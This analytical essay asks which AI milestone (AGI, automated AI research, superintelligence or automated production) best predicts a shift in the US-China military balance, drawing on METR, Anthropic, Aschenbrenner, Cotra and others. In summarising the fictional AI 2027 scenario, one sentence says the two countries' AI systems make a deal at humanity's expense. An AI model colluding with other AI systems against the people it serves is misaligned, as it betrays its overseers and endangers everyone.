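New military capabilities are the most direct route to a military shift. Economic growth could matter as much in the long run, because a richer state can pay for more ships, missiles and research. Influence over information is harder to judge. *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says AGI could transform international security most acutely through information. Weisiger, who wrote for the same centre, doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to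 act against their core interests, and adds that people might resist more fiercely if they suspect a message is AGI propaganda.

Loss of control or political effects could leave the state that builds AGI worse off. CNAS advises Washington to prepare for damage to social cohesion at home. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests judging states by their net benefits from AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with recurring accidents could then overtake the one that developed AI first. Evidence that a country has reached AGI first therefore doesn't quite show that it is getting stronger.

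CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since its owner would have to find uses for it that beat the alternatives on cost. General systems can easily fail to do this. For example, a small image-recognition program on a cheap chip can guide a drone through its last few hundred metres. An AGI that did the job slightly better but needed a data centre would be a poor replacement.

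The four phases in the CNAS framework (both states pursuing AGI, one on the cusp, one with it, both with it) allow for major events before and after AGI arrives. CNAS wants Washington to rehearse the circumstances in which it might block a Chinese AGI effort, which implies that a confrontation could come while one state is still on the cusp. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. A successful theft would shorten the phase in which only one state has AGI, perhaps before that state had gained much from it. The phases may also be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

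The framework fits less well if one side isn't racing to build AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to reach AGI. If so, China could be years behind on AGI while its forces improve steadily with less capable systems.

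Some analysts don't see AI competition as a single sprint to AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon to spread AI through a country. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. They think America may have a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI and a much shakier position in the others. A forecast based only on the lead in AGI could therefore be wrong about which way the military balance will shift.

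### How much the first state to reach AGI would gain

Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but thinks people easily overstate what the first state to have it would gain. He considers two advantages a machine could have over human commanders, better decisions and faster ones.

Better decisions have limited value because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and tosses a coin to choose. The attacker will run into the defenders half the time, however clever it is. Weisiger's historical example is the German victory over France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood this sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. AGI might have identified the German plan as the best one available,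 but the plan would still have been risky.

Prepared defences cause a similar problem. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, and defenders can disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. AGI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Weisiger also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could exploit, because the AI systems he knew in 2025 made odd mistakes.

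Speed looks more promising, since a fast enough drone swarm might overwhelm local defences. But in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an AGI-equipped force would need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. Weisiger adds that many benefits of speed would be available well before AGI. He expects a large gap between militaries that use AI effectively and those unprepared for modern war, but a smaller one between a military with AGI and an advanced military without it. The smaller gap is the relevant one for the United States and China.

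An essay in Small Wars Journal makes a far stronger claim for speed. It describes a war between two militaries that both have AGI, in which the side that slows down to let people intervene has its forces shattered. Even if this is right, it is little evidence of how the first state to get AGI would fare against a strong opponent that still doesn't have it.

A better reply to Weisiger is that an AGI advantage would be broad and cumulative. He considers battlefield uses mostly one at a time and finds a limit to each, whereas AGI could help with nearly all of them at once. Suppose a military's effectiveness is the product of eight kinds of work, from training to maintenance, and AGI makes each of them 10% better. Overall effectiveness would more than double, because 1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.14. AGI might also loosen some of the limits he identifies. If it raised productive capacity,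 as CNAS suggests it could, the state could replace lost drones faster, and its engineers could respond to the enemy's countermeasures sooner.

This is a good argument that AGI would matter, but a weaker one that reaching it first would be decisive, because the gains take time to accumulate. If one state's effectiveness grew 10% a year faster than its rival's, that state would be 61% ahead after five years but only 10% ahead after one. A short lead might therefore end before the advantage amounted to much, unless the early gains were very large. The multiplication also leaves out the risk that a military using the same AI for everything would have the same blind spot everywhere.

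Weisiger also argues, as Fearon does, that nuclear weapons would still protect a nuclear power's core interests, so even a broad and cumulative advantage might bring only conventional superiority.

### Before and after AGI

AGI is a sensible milestone for forecasting a country's overall military power. It marks roughly the point at which AI can help with most of the work involved, so slow human work in one area no longer holds back progress in another. Drones or cyberattacks may change a particular contest years earlier, so AGI is a poor milestone for forecasts about them. Suppose cheap autonomous aircraft shift the balance of air power over the western Pacific in 2030. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 and adds a three-year lag will be five years late, even if AGI arrives exactly when expected.

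The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says the risks from advanced AI grow with its reasoning, autonomy and ability to contribute to research and planning, and don't depend on a single technological milestone. It also points to a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and the capabilities that matter for national security. A forecaster who conditions on AGI should therefore assign a substantial probability to the military balance shifting without it.

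After AGI arrives, the forecast depends on how well each country adopts it, and two countries that reach it at the same time may gain very different amounts of military power. The technology would also keep improving. AI that can do most human intellectual work can presumably do much of AI research, so if a military takes three years to adopt an AGI system, that system may be obsolete within the first year.

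## The case for conditioning on automated AI research

Some forecasters choose automated AI research as their milestone because newer AI systems may appear faster than a military can adopt them. They expect automated research to arrive before many of the abilities that matter in war and to determine which country gets those abilities first.

### From faster research to military power

Supporters of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, argue that AI progress now depends on a limited number of human experts. Once AI can do their work, human ability no longer limits the pace. If chips or electricity run short, AI may help by designing faster and more efficient chips. Progress then depends only on how good the best AI is at research, so whoever has the best AI also improves fastest. A small lead grows at an increasing rate until nobody can close it, and the leader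 uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match.

If this is right, a lead in automated AI research may settle the military balance before either side has a new weapon. Automated research is a leading indicator, something that tends to change before the thing a forecaster cares about, though it has no military effect of its own. Building permits are a leading indicator of new houses. Some builders go bankrupt before they finish, but a jump in permits this year is good evidence of more houses next year.

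A leading indicator gives earlier warning than a milestone close to the military effect, but the effect is less certain to follow. Automation might speed up research less than expected, or the rival might keep up. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about the speed-up and some about whether China was keeping up.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when the automated coder will arrive partly from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. With an uplift of 2, programmers finish in one day what would take them two days without AI. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, subtracting 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help.

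In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. He also estimated that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The group's full model gives him an earlier date, October 2027, partly because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks.

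The result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April reported about 4. The automated coder is 33 months away if the starting uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, and 13 months away if it is 4.

Both figures have known problems. METR (2026) thinks its own figure is probably too low, mainly because more and more developers refused to join a study that might require them to work without AI. As for staff surveys, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier one at Anthropic was little evidence of risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up accurately.

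Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity gains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold increase still implies an uplift above 2 for researchers if each line is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

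Coding is also only part of research. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explained that AI does best on work it can check easily, because it can keep trying until the tests pass. Much research at AI companies requires expensive experiments, or good judgement about which ideas to test. There are signs that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen the wrong direction and asked its models what to do next. A model acting as judge preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the human's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because the humans had gone wrong in all these cases, the test is a better measure of progress between models than of how models compare with people.

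Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader measure. The company estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people supervised the work.

The 26% is a share of the work and can't easily be converted into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work would be finished about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because Anthropic reports that Claude does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people kept leading 74 projects and Claude added 26 minor ones, its share would be 26% without it replacing any human work.

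METR estimates that Anthropic's overall pace of progress has roughly doubled. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate rests mostly on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other AI developers.

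### Why faster workers don't mean equally fast progress

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year, 5 from more computing power and 5 from better algorithms. To improve by 20 points with the same growth in computing power, the company needs 15 points from algorithms, three times as many as before.

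Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and a company has no extra chips for experiments, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must speed up researchers about tenfold to double overall progress. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models, which is consistent with this estimate, though METR distrusts this kind of self-report.

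Other estimates of the required speed-up differ a lot. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about fivefold and reports that the AI Futures Project's model would imply about eightfold. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which Redwood's author considers far too high. So someone who believes a particular uplift figure can still be very unsure how fast AI is improving.

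The source of past progress matters too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If chips had driven most of the progress, automated researchers could have added little until someone built more chips, but they can work on algorithms directly. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, and his finding doesn't show how much of the algorithmic progress was due to AI and how much to people.

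Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had released its own record in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability.

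The evidence suggests that AI has sped up AI research considerably at one leading company without yet doing most of it. Even so, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A lead can therefore start to grow before research is mostly automated, and a forecaster who waits for the full milestone may miss the start of that growth.

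### Whether a small lead would grow

When AI speeds up AI research, a company's lead in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose an American company is four months ahead of its Chinese rival when AI doubles the American company's rate of progress. If the rival has the same chips and methods, it reaches the same point four months later and then speeds up just as much. The American company is still four months ahead, but in those four months it makes as much progress as it used to make in eight, so the gap in capability doubles.

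The lead, measured in months, grows only if the rival speeds up less than the leader, and it shrinks if the rival can copy the leader. The table shows three versions of the example one year after the leader speeds up.

| The rival's situation | Lead | Gap in capability, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| It has the same chips and methods | 4 months | 8 |
| It has fewer chips and speeds up only 1.5 times | 6 months | 12 |
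| It copies each model two months after the leader builds it | 2 months | 4 |

The dominance camp is therefore right that any lead in capability must grow if both sides follow the same path and progress keeps accelerating. But the lead in time grows only if something holds the rival back. Progress might also stop accelerating. Anthropic considers it unlikely but possible that good research judgement can't come from more data and computing power, or that chips and electricity will run short. A follower could then catch up while the leader was stuck.

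If both countries take equally long to turn AI into working forces, the leader's military advantage lasts only as long as its lead in AI, even if the gap in capability is large. A four-month lead leaves little time to defeat a great power. It might be enough if AI above a certain level gives its owner immediate dominance, as some advocates of a race to AGI imagine.

### The current gap between the United States and China

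In August 2026 the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, according to an analysis that Lifland and colleagues cite. The analysis used Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the index understates the gap, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and they doubted that it did.

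News reports more often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but American sources describe a similar trend. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a gap of 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023.

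These percentages may understate the gap. In August the AI Futures Project put the leading score on the Epoch index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. A rival 5 points behind would trail by only 3%, but that is four months of progress at that rate. If the leader's pace doubled, a four-month lead would equal 10 points.

The gap may also be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as their developers struggled with export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Gaps in particular skills, such as cyber ability, can differ from the overall gap.

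Forecasts should also compare the leading American company with whichever Chinese company is best at the time, rather than with one fixed rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong contenders in China, so if one Chinese company stalls, another may take its place.

### How capabilities leak

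Distillation is one reason the gap has stayed small. A developer collects the answers of a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker "student" to imitate them. The developer needs only the answers, so this works even if the teacher's owner keeps the model itself secret. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent about $600 to reproduce a frontier model's ability to follow instructions. He argues that export controls on chips can't preserve the American lead as long as Chinese companies can use distillation to save most of the cost of training.

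Open weights make copying easier still. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, modify it and use it for research. This helps every country that is behind, though American companies can download Chinese models too. A state can also steal what a company doesn't publish. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights as well.

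Kaplan's finding about algorithms makes leaks more worrying for the leader. An employee who moves to a rival can take an important algorithm with her, but she can't take a hundred thousand chips. If much of the leader's advantage comes from algorithms, it may be easier to lose than an advantage in hardware.

These leaks might matter less once AI does most of the research, because the leader would have a strong reason to keep its best models to itself. Distillation requires a model's answers, and a rival can't collect answers from a model that only the leader's own researchers use. If the leader used each model internally for six months before releasing it, a rival that copied the model perfectly on the day of release would still be six months behind. If AI had doubled the leader's speed, those six months would equal a year of progress at the old pace.

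Companies already withhold some of what they know, as Anthropic's redactions show. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to negotiate a period of exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release, which would delay rivals in the same way. A comparison of public models could then show a small, stable gap while the gap between the best internal models grew.

A country that stole an AI researcher would still need chips to run it and test its ideas. In Cotra's simple model, a country with the same research labour but a quarter of the chips for experiments would make discoveries at half the speed. It would be slower still if it also had fewer chips for running its AI researchers.

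Secrecy may not last. A company can't sell access to a model it keeps secret, and a competitor that releases a slightly weaker one may take its customers. A government that saw a rival pulling ahead in secret might also threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Still, the small gaps of recent years are weak evidence that future gaps will be small, because they come from a period when companies sold access to many of their best models. The argument for a widening gap is plausible, but it depends as much on how companies and governments behave as on what AI can do.

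Anyone who conditions a military forecast on automated research therefore has to forecast the size of the lead as well as the date. Suppose two analysts both expect an American company to automate AI research at the end of 2027, and both expect the United States and China to need three years to turn the results into working forces. One thinks China will be only four months behind because of leaks, and the other thinks secrecy and a shortage of chips will put it eighteen months behind. Both would expect an American advantage to begin at the end of 2030, but the first would expect it to be over by the spring of 2031 and the second would expect it to last until the middle of 2032.

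## The case for conditioning on superintelligence or on automated production

Faster AI research changes the military balance only if it eventually gives one side something that the other side's forces can't withstand. Some forecasters therefore condition their forecasts on a later milestone. Some of them choose superintelligence because they expect it to invent weapons far faster than people can, while others choose automated production because somebody still has to build the weapons.

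### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for superintelligence in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist, working day and night. If a government put them to work on military research, he expects a century of progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, and nuclear weapons and supersonic fighters a couple of years later.

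He then uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a gap of 20 to 30 years in military technology can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched enemy. Yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technological advantage consisted only of guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

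Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The arithmetic roughly works if military research runs at ten times its old pace, because each year of lead is then worth ten years of technology, and a lead of two or three years produces the Gulf War gap. A six-month lead produces a gap of only five years, and research would have to run at forty times its old pace for that lead to produce a twenty-year gap.

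He does think that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves very quickly. A few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and the first superintelligent systems might be decisive before anyone had deployed them widely. His examples are hacking that shuts down the rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader, and new biological weapons. In this scenario, the leading side's advantage comes from finding a few devastating weapons before the rival can respond, rather than from building up decades' worth of better equipment, as in the slower version of his argument.

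The leader might also have to give up part of its lead. Aschenbrenner expects that a country may need to slow down partway through, perhaps for six months, to make sure it can control its AI. At ten times the old pace, six months brings five years' worth of technological progress, and a country with a two-month lead couldn't slow down for that long without falling behind.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks because the coalition's weapons were already in service. American units had been receiving the M1 tank for about a decade, and coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The war shows how much a gap between two armed forces can matter, but a country's lead in the laboratory has the same effect only after factories have made the new weapons and soldiers have learned to use them.

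### A century of progress in a decade

The claim that research could speed up tenfold doesn't rest on Aschenbrenner alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated how much extra research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They used a standard model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

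Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They set β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

To make progress ten times faster, research effort first has to jump by a factor of about 21.5, which is 10 to the power 1/0.75. It then has to grow by about 40% a year, ten times the usual 4%, to sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, effort would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or roughly 620, times its original level.

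MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches the effort of all human researchers. In their model, this ten-million-fold increase produces more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the increase needed for a century of progress in a decade to about 10,000-fold, and still consider that much progress more likely than not.

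The result depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. In a footnote, the pair try a model in which each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about thirteen times faster, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear with this allowance. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development. Weapons research would probably be uneven too. An AI can test guidance software millions of times in simulation, but engineers eventually have to test a new rocket engine by firing it.

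In this estimate, the accelerated decade begins soon after AI research effort equals that of human researchers, possibly with a fixed lag of a few years. A very large number of AI systems at the level of human experts could together reach that point without any of them being superintelligent, so a forecaster who starts the decade at superintelligence may start it too late.

### What superintelligence might dominate

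Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish subnuclear dominance, which leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents working, from a strategic monopoly, which does not. Superintelligence could bring either. They treat it as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That speedup is a good reason to care more about superintelligence than about any single weapon, because a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft can make up for it elsewhere but would struggle to counter a new weapon every few months.

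The two kinds of dominance could arrive years apart. For subnuclear dominance, a state might need only one new kind of weapon, such as a device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. For a strategic monopoly, it must also neutralise the rival's nuclear forces, which might take much longer or prove impossible. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring both. A forecast of "dominance within three years of superintelligence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

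A rival might also attack a state's data centres before that state reached superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and they expect similar temptations if one state seems close to superintelligence. A war that began this way would come before the milestone and might prevent it, so a forecast conditioned on superintelligence would exclude that war.

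### The military sequence in *AI 2027*

Few forecasts specify when each military effect would follow each milestone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does so in a fictional scenario about the United States and China. The scenario has two endings, and the table follows the one in which both countries race ahead.

| Date in the scenario | State of AI | Military events |
|---|---|---|
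| February 2027 | AI is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once | The Pentagon sees a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. China steals the model, and American cyberattacks in retaliation do no serious immediate damage |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | No new weapons |
| August 2027 | AI does most AI research | The White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres |
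| September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | No new weapons |
| Mid-2028 | AI is far beyond the best humans in every field | Both countries are setting up special economic zones, where AI plans new factories |
| End of 2028 | AI runs much of the build-up | The zones produce a million robots a month |
| 2029 | AI remains superintelligent | Both countries have large numbers of new weapons, including insect-sized drones and new missile interceptors |

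The first military effect comes a month before the superhuman coder, and the new weapons come about two to three years after it, so no single lag from the superhuman coder could give both dates. Counting from superintelligence in mid-2028 works better for the new weapons, which follow within six to eighteen months, but it would date the advantage in cyberwarfare more than a year late.

In the scenario's other ending, the American company slows down to make its AI safer and loses its lead, as Aschenbrenner feared. Both countries announce special economic zones in February 2028, two months before superintelligence arrives. AI designs robots at superhuman speed, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say the bottleneck is physical, because people have to buy, assemble and move equipment. They suggest buying a tenth of American car factories, which could make about 100,000 robots a month.

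Neither country defeats the other in the racing ending. China is only two or three months behind for much of the story, so both countries are heavily armed by 2029. Their AI systems then make a deal at humanity's expense. Superintelligence transforms both armed forces without changing which country would win. The scenario is a set of educated guesses, so its lags are not independent evidence. But even people who expect superintelligence very soon thought mass-produced weapons would take longer.

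### Designs do not fight

The most serious objection to conditioning on superintelligence is that a design has no military effect until someone builds it. Suppose an AI designs an excellent missile interceptor in a week. If a country needs 10,000 of them and its factories can make 200 a month, building them all will take just over four years. A better design would not shorten that time unless it were also easier to make.

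The objection matters less for software. An air force could install better targeting software on drones it already owns and might gain a good deal within weeks. But some of the largest effects Aschenbrenner describes depend on millions of interceptors and billions of drones, which he expects robot factories to make. His argument therefore includes automated production, and a forecaster could reasonably use that as the milestone instead.

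*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such production could grow. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. American military planners used similar tables after the Second World War to study how fast industry could mobilise.

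In today's economy, extra machines are of little use without people to operate them, so most output goes to consumption. If factories could also produce their own robot workers, owners could reinvest far more. Using American data on 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. He assumes AI that can do the work people do, but no new technology or superintelligence.

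Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. But a country could not get that advantage at once. In his model of the transition, the whole economy takes several years to double its output, because there are few robots at first and not enough machine tools to build more. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. In an industry growing at that pace, a two-year head start means only about 41% more output.

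Automated production could also favour a different country from the one that reaches AGI first. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode from the AI research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. China is the obvious candidate. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, noted in 2024 that the electricity capacity China had built in the previous decade roughly equalled total US capacity.

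Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that a state with twice its rival's GDP could gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. That would match the largest gap in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example. But the larger economy would gain this advantage only if it spent its extra output on research and new equipment, and not just on more of what it already had.

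An industrial lead is also harder to steal, because a spy can copy an AI model or a weapon design but not a thousand factories. If one country invents a weapon and the other steals the design, the country with more factories may end up with more of the weapon. However, an enemy can find factories and bomb them.

### How automated production has to be

Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that production supremacy, the most demanding of her milestones, would leave every country with a fully automated military. If she is right, reaching it would guarantee a military transformation, but the balance may have shifted years earlier, because a country could gain a huge advantage from factories that still employed some people.

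In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debated an easier version of the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. They discussed when AI and robots could keep going and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this "self-sufficient AI" will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

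Their disagreement about military dates may be much smaller, because a country at war would still have people to do the tasks AI can't. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand the system. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. By the same arithmetic, it could grow a hundredfold if they did one task in a hundred. So in the future Lee expects, a country could build an enormous arsenal even if AI never became self-sufficient.

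The remaining work could still slow things down. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs someone on site, and that jobs such as replacing cables on telephone poles are scattered around the world. Workers freed from an office in Ohio can't immediately do these jobs.

Much of the debate is about tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep particular machines running. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating such work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profit would be large if machines rather than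 workers limit how fast a factory runs.

Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle in a military forecast than Lee's thought experiment suggests, because Taiwan will still have experts when AI becomes superintelligent, and they could teach it while they work. It is a more serious obstacle for a country without those experts, or for one trying to make a kind of weapon that nobody has built before.

### Where robots stand in 2026

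Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, while Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, particularly their hands and their durability. He cites Starship's delivery robots, simple wheeled boxes that carry lunch, as a warning. They seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier, but they still haven't, although the company has grown a lot.

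Recent progress in the software that controls robots is more encouraging. According to Binder, robots that learn from recordings of people operating machines by remote control can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But factory work also demands reliability. A robot that handled a thousand parts per shift and failed once in 25 attempts would need help about 40 times per shift. Similarly, Lee notes that the software in Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of cases years before it was reliable enough to go without a driver.

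Binder notes that general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. He expects AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate machinery too. Lee's worry about durability remains, because better software won't stop a motor in a robot's elbow from wearing out.

Cost looks like less of an obstacle. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This assumes the robot works as well as a person and rarely breaks down.

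Durability can matter as much as the rate of production. A country that makes a million robots a month will have 60 million working robots if each lasts five years, but only a million if each lasts a month. But most drones and missiles need to work only once, so a country might automate the production of weapons well before it had robots that could maintain a power grid for decades.

The time needed to build a large robot workforce also depends on how quickly output doubles. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids in the first year, a figure Cotra uses for current production. If output doubles every year, they will have made 100 million in a little over thirteen years, which falls within Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to that many robots. If it doubles every six months, they will need about seven years.

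### How superintelligence could get around the factories

People who prefer superintelligence as the milestone have a good reply to the objection about factories, because superintelligence would help build them. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine it instructing every worker through a phone or augmented-reality glasses while tracking every supplier. They guess that a country could then convert its factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War, though they are very uncertain. One of their examples, which they take with "a massive grain of salt", is a claim that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time.

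This doesn't require good robots. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, and that this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He doubts that people would put up with it, although they might accept more of it during a war. If they did, superintelligence could raise military production well before production was automated.

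The other reply is that some weapons need very little production. A cyberattack needs none, and a few spies could smuggle in enough small drones to attack a military base. Cotra also suggests that superintelligent AI could skip robots by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but that a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

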